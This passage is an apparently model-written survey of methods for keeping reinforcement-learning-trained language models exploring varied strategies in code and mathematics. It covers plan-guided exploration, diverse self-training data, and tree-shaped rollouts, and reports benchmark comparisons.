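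### Diversity or test feedback?

Reflection gives SGE more information as well as more variety. Under GRPO, the policy gets test output only from its first program in the same episode, while SGE can also show it what went wrong in earlier rollouts. For programming, the policy is prompted to find and fix the flaw in the failed plan, whereas in AndroidWorld it is explicitly prompted to try something new. In the team's programming example, the policy corrects the old plan to handle a special case it had missed, which is closer to debugging than to trying another algorithm.

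Learning from test output can produce large gains without any search over plans. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, let the policy write a program and then show the same model the problem again, together with the test output or a successful program from the same group. The software recalculates the probability of every token in the original program with this extra information. The advantage of a token is

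A = ln(probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.30 to 0.06, its advantage is ln(0.06/0.30), or about −1.61. The update therefore targets the likely mistake, whereas GRPO would penalise every token in the failed program equally.

This method scored 48.8% with Qwen3-8B on 131 LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. The policies trained against half of each problem's tests and were scored on all of them. The 7.6-point gain is close to SGE's 7.2-point lead on unseen problems. The two studies used different models and problems, so the similarity proves little, but feedback could clearly account for much of SGE's result.

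Hübotter and colleagues also varied what the model sees when it re-evaluates a program. These are the results after 60 training steps:

| Information shown | Accuracy after training | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Test output | 39.9% | 0.40 |
| A successful program from the group | 42.6% | 0.41 |
| Both | 48.3% | 0.38 |
| Both, plus the failed program | 44.5% | 0.23 |

Showing test output along with the successful program added 5.7 points over showing the program alone. Including the failed program as well reduced both accuracy and entropy. It also made the untrained model more likely to repeat its mistake, with new programs producing the same test output as before in 30% of cases, up from 10%. Reflecting on a failure can therefore narrow exploration by anchoring the model to its first idea. SGE shows the failed plan instead of the failed code, which may reduce this effect, but Szot and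 colleagues didn't measure it separately.

Test feedback can't explain all of SGE's gain, because removing mixed-temperature sampling made training worse, and that sampling adds no information about the tests. How much of the gain comes from test feedback is unknown. Researchers could find out by repeating the reflection without the test output, or by giving the GRPO baseline test output from earlier rollouts without asking for new plans.

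### RLAD

In SGE, a plan's reward comes only from the one program that follows it. *RLAD* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) rewards plans separately, by training one model to write them and another to use them. Its plans, called abstractions, are short descriptions of techniques, useful facts or common pitfalls. For a problem about least common multiples, one abstraction is to describe each divisor by its prime exponents.

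The abstraction generator reads a problem and writes an abstraction. The solver then makes several attempts at the problem with that abstraction in its prompt. The rewards are

generator's reward = the solver's success rate with this abstraction

solver's reward = 1 if the answer is correct and the prompt included an abstraction, otherwise 0

If the solver succeeds in six of eight attempts, the generator's reward is 0.75. The solver also trains on some problems without an abstraction, where its reward is zero even for a correct answer. This is meant to stop it from ignoring the abstractions, since it can increase its reward only on problems that have one. On problems without one, a KL penalty keeps its answers close to the original model's. The prompt forbids the generator from giving away the answer, and a language model checks for leaks.

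To give the generator a starting point, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the first abstractions by summarising several attempts at each problem. The team kept those that improved the success rate of a weaker model, GPT-4.1-mini, and the generator first learned to imitate them. It then trained offline, in batches, because running the solver for every new abstraction would have taken too much compute, while the solver used ordinary reinforcement learning.

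These rewards don't favour different abstractions over similar ones. Variety comes from sampling several abstractions per problem, and the generator could in principle collapse onto one abstraction, just as a policy collapses. Solutions based on different abstractions were less alike than solutions based on the same one or on none, but this was measured with text embeddings, which can also pick up differences in wording.

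With Qwen3-1.7B, the accuracies on three sets of mathematics problems were as follows:

| | DAPO, no abstraction | RLAD, no abstraction | RLAD, average of four abstractions | RLAD, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 38.0% | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| DeepScaleR Hard | 21.7% | 23.5% | 24.8% | 35.5% |
| AMC 2023 | 86.4% | 87.3% | 88.4% | 91.7% |

The average over four abstractions is the realistic figure, because a user wouldn't know which was best. The paper's introduction reports a 44% improvement over DAPO on AIME 2025, but these figures give a relative gain of 12% on average, or 27% with the best abstraction. When the solver worked without abstractions, RLAD was only slightly ahead of DAPO, so most of the benefit depends on having an abstraction at test time.

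RLAD also did better than the DAPO model when both generated many samples. On AIME 2025, RLAD had a pass rate of 0.71 with 16 abstractions and 16 solutions for each, while DAPO had 0.65 with 256 direct solutions. With 65,536 solutions, the rates were 0.87 and 0.82. These comparisons don't count the compute used to write the abstractions. The benchmark has 30 problems, so each difference amounts to about two problems.

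Abstractions from the trained generator also helped a much stronger solver, o4-mini, raising its pass@1 from 80.4% to 85.8% and its pass@4 from 84.8% to 90.0%. The generator had learned from o4-mini's own abstractions, so some of the content it supplied may have come from o4-mini.

When Szot and colleagues used RLAD as a baseline for programming, it did worse than plain GRPO. They suggest that the KL penalty slowed its training. The original used separate models to write plans and solve problems, and relied on a warm start from a stronger model. Their version used one model for both roles, and they describe no warm start. Their model also wrote two programs per episode, with test output in between, instead of giving a single answer to a mathematics problem. The result shows that this simplified version suits their setting poorly, but it is weak evidence against training a separate plan writer.

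*CoRe-Code* (2026) applies the two roles to programming, with a planner and a coder that each receive specialised initial training followed by GRPO. It reports higher accuracy than its base models and existing methods. Raising the rollouts from two to four improved pass@1 for both roles. This fits the view that planners also need to explore, though four is a very small group.

### Varied hints without test feedback

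Two later methods vary the strategy without showing the policy any test output, so they are a cleaner test of whether variety itself helps. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write two short hints, such as "Generating functions", for each training problem, and used them without checking their quality. Half the time, a rollout receives one of the two hints at random, and otherwise it receives none.

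On five sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B trained with eight rollouts per problem averaged 48.9% with the hints and 45.4% with ordinary GRPO. GRPO needed 32 rollouts to reach 48.7%, at 2.9 times the training compute. The hints also beat GRPO on LiveCodeBench at every group size up to 64. Randomly chosen hints worked better than those that had scored highest in a test with known answers, which suggests that the hints help because of their variety rather than their quality. They also beat hints that the policy wrote for itself. This may be a weakness for methods like SGE, whose plans all come from the policy, although SGE does more to make its plans differ.

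A policy trained with hints must work without them at test time. Lee, Park and colleagues add a term to the training loss that makes successful answers more likely when the prompt contains only the problem. SGE has no equivalent term. About a third of its plans come from reflection prompts, which aren't used at test time, so it relies on the improvement carrying over through the shared weights.

Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, took their strategies from the model itself. They grouped the internal representations of its solutions to math problems and found five strategies that a short instruction could reliably bring out. Their method, PSRA, first tries each problem twice with each instruction and twice with no instruction. It then uses the remaining rollouts where a mix of passes and failures is most likely.

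They tested this on problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Every method used 22 rollouts per training problem. The policy trained with PSRA solved 26% of the previously failed problems, compared with 17% for GRPO and 19% for a version with randomly selected guidance prompts. For 73% of the problems it recovered, its first correct solution used a strategy other than the base model's most common one. The gain in average accuracy was smaller, from 34.6% with GRPO to 36.9% with PSRA for the seven-billion-parameter model. The method has been tried only on Qwen2.5 models trained on mathematics.

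The same study found that instructions can lose their effect during training. Under GRPO, the policy began to use some strategies without being told to, but it stopped responding to instructions to use others before it had learned to use them unprompted. PSRA therefore keeps training the policy to solve problems both with and without the instructions. When Cui, Long and colleagues removed the training with instructions, entropy fell faster, more groups had the same reward for every response, and final performance was worse.

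## Can varied plans before reinforcement learning prevent the narrowing?

Fine-tuning can also teach a policy several strategies before reinforcement learning starts. The model writes varied solutions, and the trainer fine-tunes it on them so that even its less common strategies are likely enough to appear in the rollouts. The PlanSearch paper had already suggested training on the output of its search.

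### Why self-training repeats a favourite strategy

In ordinary self-training, a model samples several answers to each problem, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the trainer fine-tunes the model on the rest. Many developers use this as a warm-up for reinforcement learning.

The checker removes wrong answers but does not balance the strategies among the correct ones. In the earlier example, the policy used strategy A 70% of the time and B 20%, and both passed. After filtering, the training set is 78% A and 22% B, still a ratio of 3.5 to 1.

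On hard problems, every program the model samples may fail. Suppose a model uses its favourite strategy 95% of the time and succeeds with it in 1% of attempts, while an alternative that it uses 5% of the time succeeds in 40%. Four independent samples include a passing program 11% of the time. If exactly one of the four is made to use the alternative, the chance rises to 42%.

*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of ordinary self-training on a three-billion-parameter Llama model. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, pass@1 rose from 11.1% to 13.0%, but pass@64 stayed at 46.3%.

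### GROOT and Verbalized Sampling

*Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) compares two ways of getting more varied training data from the same model. In both, the model writes all the plans for a problem in one call, then turns each plan into a program in a separate call.

With GROOT, the model builds a decision tree whose top branches are different strategies and whose lower branches are choices within a strategy. It then picks four paths from root to leaf, balancing variety against the chance of success, and describes each path as a plan. Any two paths split somewhere, so the plans should differ in at least one decision the model treated as important. PlanSearch, by contrast, never shows the model the other branches.

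The second method adapts a prompt that Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, developed mainly for open-ended tasks. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities. Zhang and colleagues trace the lack of variety to human feedback, because raters tend to prefer familiar text. If the reward includes a bonus of α · ln π_ref(y) for familiarity, the best policy under the usual KL penalty becomes

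π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If α is twice β, γ is 3, and two equally good answers with shares of 60% and 40% under the reference model end up at 77% and 23%. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from 6,874 pairs of equally correct responses as 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the reference model. According to this account, a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, whereas a model asked for a distribution of jokes gives a typical distribution, which contains several.

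Unit tests do not give familiar text higher scores, so this explanation applies to code only through any earlier preference training. The probabilities may also add little, since in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) the method did about as well as asking for a list of all the answers.

Gurung and colleagues ask for four plans with probabilities instead of four finished answers. For both methods, the prompt for the program includes one plan as a hidden instruction, along with a direction to reason as if the idea were the model's own. The software discards any response that mentions the plan. The fine-tuning data therefore pairs the original problem with an ordinary-looking solution, and the trained model needs no plan at test time.

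### One problem, three methods

One of the training problems involves a railway with up to 500 cities and 200,000 trains. For each of up to 100,000 queries, the program must count the trains that run entirely between two given cities. When asked directly, the model compared every train with every query, which can take 20 billion checks. None of its eight attempts passed.

GROOT's tree had four main branches: checking every train directly, using a two-dimensional range structure, sorting the trains and queries and then sweeping through them, and using binary search. The model took one path from each branch, and three of the four programs passed. With Verbalized Sampling, the four plans had stated probabilities of 0.95, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15, which add up to 1.40. Only the plan rated 0.10 led to a passing program.

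The programs did not always follow their plans. GROOT's first plan was the direct check, and the plan's description included a warning that this would be too slow. The program instead sorted the trains and kept running totals in a Fenwick tree, a data structure that makes such counts fast. The successful Verbalized Sampling plan described a sweep, but its program built a table of counts for every pair of cities and answered each query with one subtraction.

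A plan can therefore help by moving the model away from its default approach, even if the model doesn't follow the plan. But four different plans may lead to fewer than four different strategies. Gurung and colleagues judge diversity by its effect on later performance and do not count the strategies in their training data.

### What the varied data achieved

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and competitive-programming problems from the Cobalt collection. The team kept only "frontier" problems, which the model had solved at most twice in 64 independent attempts. With four samples for each of 1,833 training problems, GROOT solved 155 and independent sampling solved 42. Raising the temperature to 1.5 increased independent sampling's total to 60. GROOT's extra planning call adds roughly a quarter to the compute per problem.

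Raising the temperature helped more for the plans than for the code. Raising the planning temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 increased the number of problems GROOT solved from 146 to 169, averaged over the temperature settings for the code. Raising the code temperature helped only up to 1.0. This matches the reasoning behind mixed-temperature sampling.

The team then fine-tuned the model on the passing programs and tested it on two other benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and OJBench. The scores are averages over the two:

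| Training data | Examples | Frontier problems, pass@64 | All problems, pass@1 | All problems, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.2% | 21.8% | 34.3% |
| Independent, 4 samples | 44 | 5.2% | 21.4% | 34.2% |
| Independent, 64 samples, temperature 1.5 | 1,080 | 7.9% | 21.9% | 36.0% |
| GROOT, 4 samples | 220 | 15.5% | 20.6% | 40.9% |
| Verbalized Sampling, 4 samples | 194 | 17.5% | 20.9% | 42.0% |

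The frontier results exaggerate the benefit because the team selected problems on which independent sampling had failed. On the full test sets, pass@64 still rose by 6.6 and 7.7 points, while pass@1 fell by about one point. The fine-tuned model could solve more problems within 64 attempts, but its first answer was no better. The gains came mostly on problems of intermediate difficulty. On the hardest tier of OJBench, training with GROOT's data raised pass@64 only from 2.0% to 2.4%.

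The comparison at four samples is also uneven. With 44 examples, batches of 48 and four passes over the data, the model trained on independent samples received only about four updates, compared with about 20 for GROOT. The lack of change in the independent-sample model's score is therefore unsurprising. The 64-sample set is a fairer comparison because it allowed about 90 updates, and the model trained on it still reached only 7.9%. The best result from independent sampling was 9.2%, with eight samples at the higher temperature.

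### Training on wrong answers

To separate the effect of variety from that of correctness, Gurung and colleagues also trained the model only on programs that had failed. Frontier pass@64 was 12.8% with GROOT's failures and 14.8% with those from Verbalized Sampling, both well above any result from correct independent samples. Using correct programs added 2.7 points in each case.

The sets of failures were much larger, at roughly 7,000 programs each, but size doesn't explain the result. More than 100,000 failed programs, from 64 independent samples per problem, gave a score of only 7.4%.

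The failures may have taught the model a way of reasoning rather than a set of strategies. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained several models on mathematical reasoning that ended in wrong answers. The solutions came from ordinary sampling, yet these models reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained on correct reasoning. Yu and colleagues conclude that such training mainly teaches habits like breaking a problem into steps and sustaining a long derivation.

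Answer length suggests that something similar happened here. On Cobalt training problems, about 3% of the original model's answers hit the limit of 8,192 tokens, and training on four independent samples did not change this. The share rose to 28% after training with GROOT and 33% with Verbalized Sampling. The varied data evidently taught the model to write much longer answers, so its 64 attempts also used more computation. Doubling the limit raised frontier pass@64 to 20.1% with GROOT and 22.8% with Verbalized Sampling, but only to 5.8% with independent samples. Gurung and colleagues don't report a comparison at equal numbers of tokens, which would show how much of the gain came from longer reasoning.

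RRV and colleagues found that training on varied but wrong answers hurt their Llama model. The answers were incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, each using a different approach. After reinforcement learning, the model did worse on all six benchmarks than one without this earlier training, and adding more approaches didn't help. One possible reason for the conflicting results is that a failed attempt at a very hard programming problem can contain mostly sound reasoning, while a wrong answer to a school problem more often reflects a basic mistake. The models and subjects also differed, so the conflict remains unresolved.

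### Comparison with a larger teacher

Gurung and colleagues also generated training data with Qwen3-235B, a model from the same family with nearly 60 times as many parameters. With the longer token limit, training on the larger model's independent samples gave a frontier pass@64 of 13.4%, compared with 20.1% and 22.8% for the two methods of generating varied data with the small model. When the larger model generated the varied data, both methods gave about 18%, still below the small model's results.

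*Shape of Thought* (2025) finds that model-written reasoning with wrong final answers can be better training data than correct human solutions, and argues that a student model may learn more easily from text close to its own. The pattern did not hold for a second model, Nemotron3-Nano-4B. With a 120-billion-parameter teacher, its score with Verbalized Sampling rose from 20.8% to 27.4%.

According to the abstract, training on the student's varied but incorrect answers works better than training on the teacher's independent ones. This holds on the two held-out benchmarks with the shorter token limit, where training on GROOT's failures gave 12.8%, on Verbalized Sampling's failures 14.8%, and on the teacher's correct samples 12.4%. On Cobalt, the teacher's data did better, with 36.5% against 26.4% for GROOT's failures and 29.1% for Verbalized Sampling's.

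### Why the starting point might matter

A more even starting policy should narrow more slowly. In the three-strategy example, each update multiplied the ratio of A to B by e^0.05. If training instead starts with A at 50%, B at 40% and C still at 10%, the factor is e^0.01. The chance that a group of eight rollouts contains no B also falls, from 17% to under 2%.

RRV and colleagues derive a related result for a position where N tokens share nearly all the probability equally. One update on a sampled token changes its probability by about

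η · A · (1/N) · (1 − 1/N)

where η is the learning rate and A is the advantage. The coefficient is 0.25 for two tokens and 0.06 for sixteen, so the policy commits to one option more slowly when it has more of them. The paper concludes that this prevents collapse, but the formula only shows that it slows each step. Nothing in the update restores an option that has lost ground.

Their experiment is a more direct test. The model wrote up to 64 correct solutions to each of about 7,100 school mathematics problems, each guided by a different heuristic from George Pólya's book *How to Solve It*, such as working backwards. After fine-tuning on these, the model trained with GRPO. The average pass@64 on six mathematics benchmarks was as follows:

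| Preparation | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 44.2% |
| Ordinary self-training | 46.3% | 45.7% |
| 16 approaches per problem | 47.7% | 48.1% |
| 64 approaches per problem | 48.2% | 47.6% |

GRPO lowered pass@64 by about two points without preparation, but left it nearly unchanged after preparation with varied approaches. Variety also mattered more than the number of problems. When both datasets had 7,408 examples, 16 approaches to each of 463 problems gave better results after reinforcement learning than one solution to each of 7,408 problems.

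This study's evidence for code comes only from HumanEval. After reinforcement learning on programming problems, models with varied preparation scored 52.3% and 52.8%, compared with 51.1% without it. *PRISM* (2026) reports that training a model for diversity first preserved variety during reinforcement learning in mathematics and code, whereas ordinary fine-tuning led to collapse.

### What happened during reinforcement learning on code

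Gurung and colleagues continued training their Qwen models with MaxRL, which favours success over many attempts. These are the pass@64 scores on the two held-out benchmarks, averaged over three runs:

| Starting point | Frontier, before | Frontier, after | All problems, before | All problems, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.2% | 11.4% | 34.3% | 37.7% |
| Independent, 4 samples | 5.2% | 10.9% | 34.2% | 37.5% |
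| GROOT, 4 samples | 15.5% | 18.0% | 40.9% | 42.6% |
| GROOT, 8 samples | 14.7% | 15.4% | 40.2% | 40.5% |
| Verbalized Sampling, 4 samples | 17.5% | 16.0% | 42.0% | 41.2% |
| Verbalized Sampling, 8 samples | 15.9% | 17.0% | 41.1% | 41.7% |

Every model with varied preparation scored higher after reinforcement learning than those without it. But on the full test sets, the four-sample Verbalized Sampling model's pass@1 rose from 20.9% to 22.5% while its pass@64 fell, the usual sign of narrowing. Its pass@64 still rose from 30.2% to 37.8% on frontier problems from Cobalt, so the narrowing was confined to less familiar problems.

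The team recommends GROOT as preparation for reinforcement learning. In code, that advice depends on the sample budget, because GROOT scored higher on frontier problems with four samples per problem (18.0% against 16.0%) but lower with eight (15.4% against 17.0%).

The choice of MaxRL also limits what this experiment can show about narrowing, because even the original model's pass@64 rose during training, so there was no general decline for a varied start to prevent. The team used GRPO on a second task, planning the next passage of a novel. A plan succeeded if it made the real passage sufficiently easier for the model to predict. With a 10% threshold, the share of passages with at least one successful plan in 32 rose from 15.0% to 26.3% for GROOT, but fell from 16.6% to 8.7% for Verbalized Sampling and from 9.5% to 5.0% for the original model. This was a single run. The reward also penalised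 plans that suited unrelated passages, so the declines are not purely a loss of variety.

### When the head start disappears

On Nemotron, varied preparation made training faster without clearly improving the final result. The model prepared with Verbalized Sampling reached a pass@8 of 40% on the validation problems after 28 steps, the GROOT model after 48, and the original model after 68. After training, frontier pass@64 on the held-out benchmarks was 33.6% with Verbalized Sampling, 33.3% with four independent samples, 31.0% with GROOT and 30.3% with no preparation. Verbalized Sampling had started training 12 points ahead of independent sampling.

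*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) found a similar convergence in mathematics. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Base on increasing amounts of data greatly improved its score before reinforcement learning but left its score afterward unchanged. With a Mistral model, the same procedure improved the scores both before and after reinforcement learning.

In one set of their Llama runs, the score after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in the final score. Training on the shortest examples, for instance, gave quick early gains but worse final results. Pass@k at large k predicted the final score better, which fits the idea that reinforcement learning turns occasional successes into reliable ones. *PriFT* (2026) likewise found that models trained with one fine-tuning method started out stronger than those trained with ordinary fine-tuning but gained less from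 reinforcement learning, especially in pass@16.

Even pass@k can mislead when comparing individual models before reinforcement learning. On Nemotron, preparation with eight independent samples gave a higher frontier pass@64 than preparation with four (14.9% against 8.8%), but a lower one after reinforcement learning (27.7% against 33.3%).

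## What does branching into a tree add?

Most of the training methods described so far generate each rollout independently, from the prompt to the end. A tree-shaped rollout reuses the beginning of an existing answer. The software picks a branch point, keeps the text before it and has the model write one or more new continuations. Each complete path from the prompt to an ending is one answer, or leaf. These trees consist of the answer text itself, unlike GROOT's, which contained descriptions of strategies.

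*Tree of Thoughts* (2023) popularised tree search at test time for language models. The model proposes several next steps in its reasoning, a scoring step rates them, and the search continues from the most promising. Li and Tao (2026) reimplemented the method in *LiTS*, a software framework for tree search, using a separate model to score the steps. On 100 competition mathematics problems, Llama3-8B solved 39% with tree search and 17% with one ordinary step-by-step answer per problem. The tree search generated 1.53 million tokens, about 119 times as many as the single answers, so a fairer baseline would sample many answers independently and use the same scoring model to choose among them.

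In reinforcement learning, a tree can help in three ways. Well-chosen branch points may make the rollouts more varied. Comparing branches that start from the same point shows which continuation did better, so training can credit individual steps more precisely. The model also generates a shared beginning only once, so the same number of tokens yields more answers.

### Savings from shared beginnings

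If branch points are spread evenly along an answer, a new branch requires generating on average half as many tokens as a new answer. One full answer with four branches therefore gives five answers for the number of tokens in three.

Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this to train agents that answer questions with a search engine. In their method, Tree-GRPO, each node of the tree is a complete step, made up of a thought, a search query and its results. The software starts M trees and adds N branches to each tree in each of L rounds:

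number of answers = M · (1 + L·N)

cost in full answers ≈ M · (1 + L·N/2)

Two trees with two branches each produce six answers in total, using the compute of four. The paper's printed formula for compute omits M from the second term, but the budgets in its experiments match the version above.

*TreePO* (2025) branches after segments of a fixed length. It also saves computation by stopping unpromising branches early, according to *Lookahead Tree-Based Rollouts for Enhanced Trajectory-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2025). *Reinforced Efficient Reasoning via Semantically Diverse Exploration* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared TreePO with GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks. TreePO's average pass@8 was lower for two of three models (46.1% against 48.5%, and 26.9% against 28.4%) and slightly higher for the third (50.2% against 49.6%). These results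 suggest that branching at regular intervals adds little useful variety, but the comparison fixed the number of rollouts at eight, so it did not account for the computation TreePO saves in producing them.

### TreeRL

Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *TreeRL*, branch where the policy is uncertain. Four numbers, (M, N, L, T), describe a search:

1. The policy writes M complete answers to a problem, and each becomes the trunk of a tree.
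2. In each tree, the software finds the N most uncertain tokens, ignoring those near the end of an answer.
3. From each of these positions, the policy writes T new continuations.
4. The software repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has completed L rounds.

The number of leaves is M · (1 + N·L·T). With (M, N, L, T) = (6, 2, 1, 2), each of the six starting answers gains 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 branches, so the search produces 6 × 5 = 30 answers.

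The team calls its uncertainty measure entropy, but the formula uses −ln p of the token the policy drew. The search therefore looks for places where the policy drew unlikely tokens. In the duplicate-finding example, the opening token `for`, with probability 0.1, would score 2.30, and `seen`, with probability 0.4, would score 0.92, although both come from the same distribution. The most common branching tokens included mathematical symbols and words such as "Since", "But" and "wait".

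Hou and colleagues compared the search with independent sampling on 500 olympiad mathematics problems, using a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B:

| Sampling method | Answers | Tokens | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16 | 19,858 | 52.4% |
| Tree, random branch points | 30 | 24,213 | 54.8% |
| Tree, uncertain branch points | 30 | 22,268 | 56.9% |
| Independent | 64 | 79,367 | 67.4% |
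| Tree, random branch points | 136 | 89,452 | 70.0% |
| Tree, uncertain branch points | 136 | 77,768 | 71.0% |

In the smaller comparison, the tree that branched at uncertain tokens used 12% more tokens than independent sampling. The larger comparison is fairer because the tree used slightly fewer tokens, and its solve rate was still 3.6 points higher. Branching at uncertain tokens instead of random ones accounted for one of those points and shortened the search by 13%.

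The team then trained the same model on mathematics, using either 16 independent rollouts per problem or the 30 leaves of a tree. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks and LiveCodeBench was 41.6% with independent rollouts and 44.5% with trees. On LiveCodeBench alone, the scores were 18.2% and 20.8%. With a second model, GLM4-9B, the average was also higher with trees, but the LiveCodeBench score was lower, at 15.8% compared with 16.6%.

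Much of the gain seems to come from training on more responses. When the 14-billion-parameter model trained on only 16 responses from each tree, its average was about 41.3%, no better than with independent rollouts. Training on 30 responses also takes more computation, and generating them took about twice as long because current inference software isn't optimised for trees.

### Branching after the strategy is fixed

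TreeRL's branch points fall roughly evenly along each answer. If the first few tokens determine the strategy, most branches will inherit it.

Suppose the policy picks the right strategy for a problem with probability 0.1. Among sixteen independent answers, at least one uses that strategy with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.81. Four trees with four leaves each also give sixteen answers, but if they branch after the strategy is fixed, they contain only four independent choices of strategy, and the probability falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

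The trees are cheaper, which makes up for some of this loss. If the branches start halfway through an answer, the four trees cost as much as ten independent answers. The better choice then depends on how hard the strategy is to carry out. These are the chances of getting at least one passing program:

| Chance that a program using the right strategy passes | 16 independent answers | 10 independent answers | Four trees of four |
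|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

With the same amount of computation, branching after the strategy is fixed does much worse when the main difficulty is finding the strategy, and somewhat better when the main difficulty is implementing it. Earlier evidence suggests that code is often closer to the first case, since GPT-4o-mini's success rates moved towards 0% or 100% once its plan was fixed. Branching earlier avoids this problem but saves little computation, because the answers share little text.

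An experiment in *Let It Calm* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) supports early branching. The researchers took a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, branched its answers at different points and chose the final answer by majority vote. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, early branches consistently did better than late ones. This would happen if late branches repeat the same mistakes, because a majority vote can't correct an error that most of the answers share. The experiment did not test whether early branching makes it more likely that at least one answer is correct, which is what matters for code that can be checked with tests.

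Yang, Yang and colleagues attribute the result to entropy, which falls on average as an answer gets longer. Individual answers can differ. In the duplicate-finding function, the problem almost fully determines the header, and the choice of algorithm comes right after it. A rule that always branches at the first token would miss that choice.

Using fewer, larger trees also reduces the number of independent beginnings. Ji and colleagues warn that this narrows exploration, but their results with Qwen2.5-3B are mixed. All three tree settings below produce 24 answers, at a cost of roughly 14 to 16 independent ones:

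| Rollouts | Questions needing one search | Questions needing several |
|---|---|---|
| 16 independent | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| 8 trees of 3 | 51.7% | 36.1% |
| 6 trees of 4 | 51.7% | 36.5% |
| 4 trees of 6 | 51.2% | 37.3% |

Reducing the number of trees to four removed the small advantage over independent sampling on the simpler questions, but four trees did best on the harder ones. This is probably because larger trees allow better credit assignment for intermediate steps.

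### LATR

A branch can begin with a different word and then return to the same argument, as when "calculate" replaces "compute". Xing and colleagues try to prevent this with Lookahead Tree-Based Rollouts (LATR), which checks whether a new branch really diverges:

1. **Branch.** Each existing branch continues with its most likely next token. Another token starts a new branch if its probability is above 0.25 and less than 0.15 below that of the most likely token.
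2. **Look ahead.** The new branch and its parent both continue.
3. **Prune.** After 20, 30 and 50 tokens, the software computes the edit distance between the two continuations, which is the number of tokens it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by their length. It removes the new branch if the distance is below 0.4 at any of these checks.

Once there are eight branches, the policy finishes them by ordinary random sampling. The tree reached eight branches after an average of 65 to 132 tokens, depending on the model, so the branching happens early.

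LATR guarantees a branch for likely alternatives but excludes rare ones. In the duplicate-finding example, `seen` (probability 0.4) and `return` (0.3) each get a branch, while the sorting solution (0.2) and the pairwise comparison (0.1) do not.

Xing and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They generated eight rollouts per problem, either with LATR or by sampling independently.

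| Training | Countdown pass@1 | Countdown pass@8 | Mathematics pass@1 | Mathematics pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, independent | 65.9% | 73.9% | 24.1% | 51.3% |
| GRPO, LATR | 70.9% | 77.4% | 28.4% | 51.9% |
| DAPO, independent | 70.7% | 78.0% | 26.8% | 53.1% |
| DAPO, LATR | 74.7% | 81.5% | 32.5% | 54.1% |

On mathematics problems, LATR mostly made the policy more reliable and barely changed how many it could solve in eight attempts. Pruning was essential. Without it, DAPO with LATR reached a pass@1 of 71.0% on Countdown, about the same as with independent rollouts. LATR made each training step about 10% slower.

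It is less clear how much variety LATR adds. Before training, it raised the average number of distinct final answers among eight Countdown rollouts from 6.3 to 6.9. But the team compared answers by their numerical value, and every correct solution to a Countdown puzzle has the same value. The count therefore reflects variety among wrong answers, and finding a second correct method doesn't raise it. Edit distance is also a flawed measure of variety in code, because renaming variables alone raises it.

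The same study tested TreeRL's search with ordinary advantages, training on eight answers per problem. This did no better than independent sampling on Countdown, with a pass@1 of 65.3% under GRPO and 66.3% under DAPO. Xing and colleagues infer that TreeRL's gains come mainly from its finer credit assignment. However, TreeRL also lost its lead when trained with that credit rule on only 16 answers, so the number of answers must matter too.

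### Branching by meaning

High token entropy can reflect a choice between synonyms. ROSE, the method of Zhao and colleagues, looks for positions where the likely next tokens also differ in meaning. It considers the 20 most likely tokens and computes a semantic entropy:

score = H · (1 − Σ p_i · p_j · cos(e_i, e_j))

H is the token entropy, the sum runs over all pairs of tokens, and e_i is the model's embedding of token i. The cosine is close to 1 for tokens with similar embeddings. The paper's printed formula omits the "1 −" but keeps the minus sign, which would give the highest scores to positions where the policy is most certain, so the version above follows the paper's description instead.

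Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, so the entropy is 0.69. If they are near-synonyms with a cosine similarity of 0.9, the score is 0.03. If their cosine similarity is 0.1, the score is 0.31, so the software gives much higher priority to branching there.

ROSE adds one answer at a time until it has eight. Before each one, it has a 50% chance of starting again from the prompt instead of branching. Zhao and colleagues varied this chance and measured average pass@8 on the four mathematics benchmarks:

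| Chance of a fresh start | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one tree) | 26.4% | 48.8% | 49.3% |
| 0.5 | 31.0% | 51.9% | 55.2% |
| 1 (independent) | 28.6% | 47.2% | 51.0% |

Growing all eight answers from a single tree did worse than sampling them independently for two of the three models. This is clearer evidence than Tree-GRPO's that too few separate starts can hurt. Mixing separate starts with branches did best for all three.

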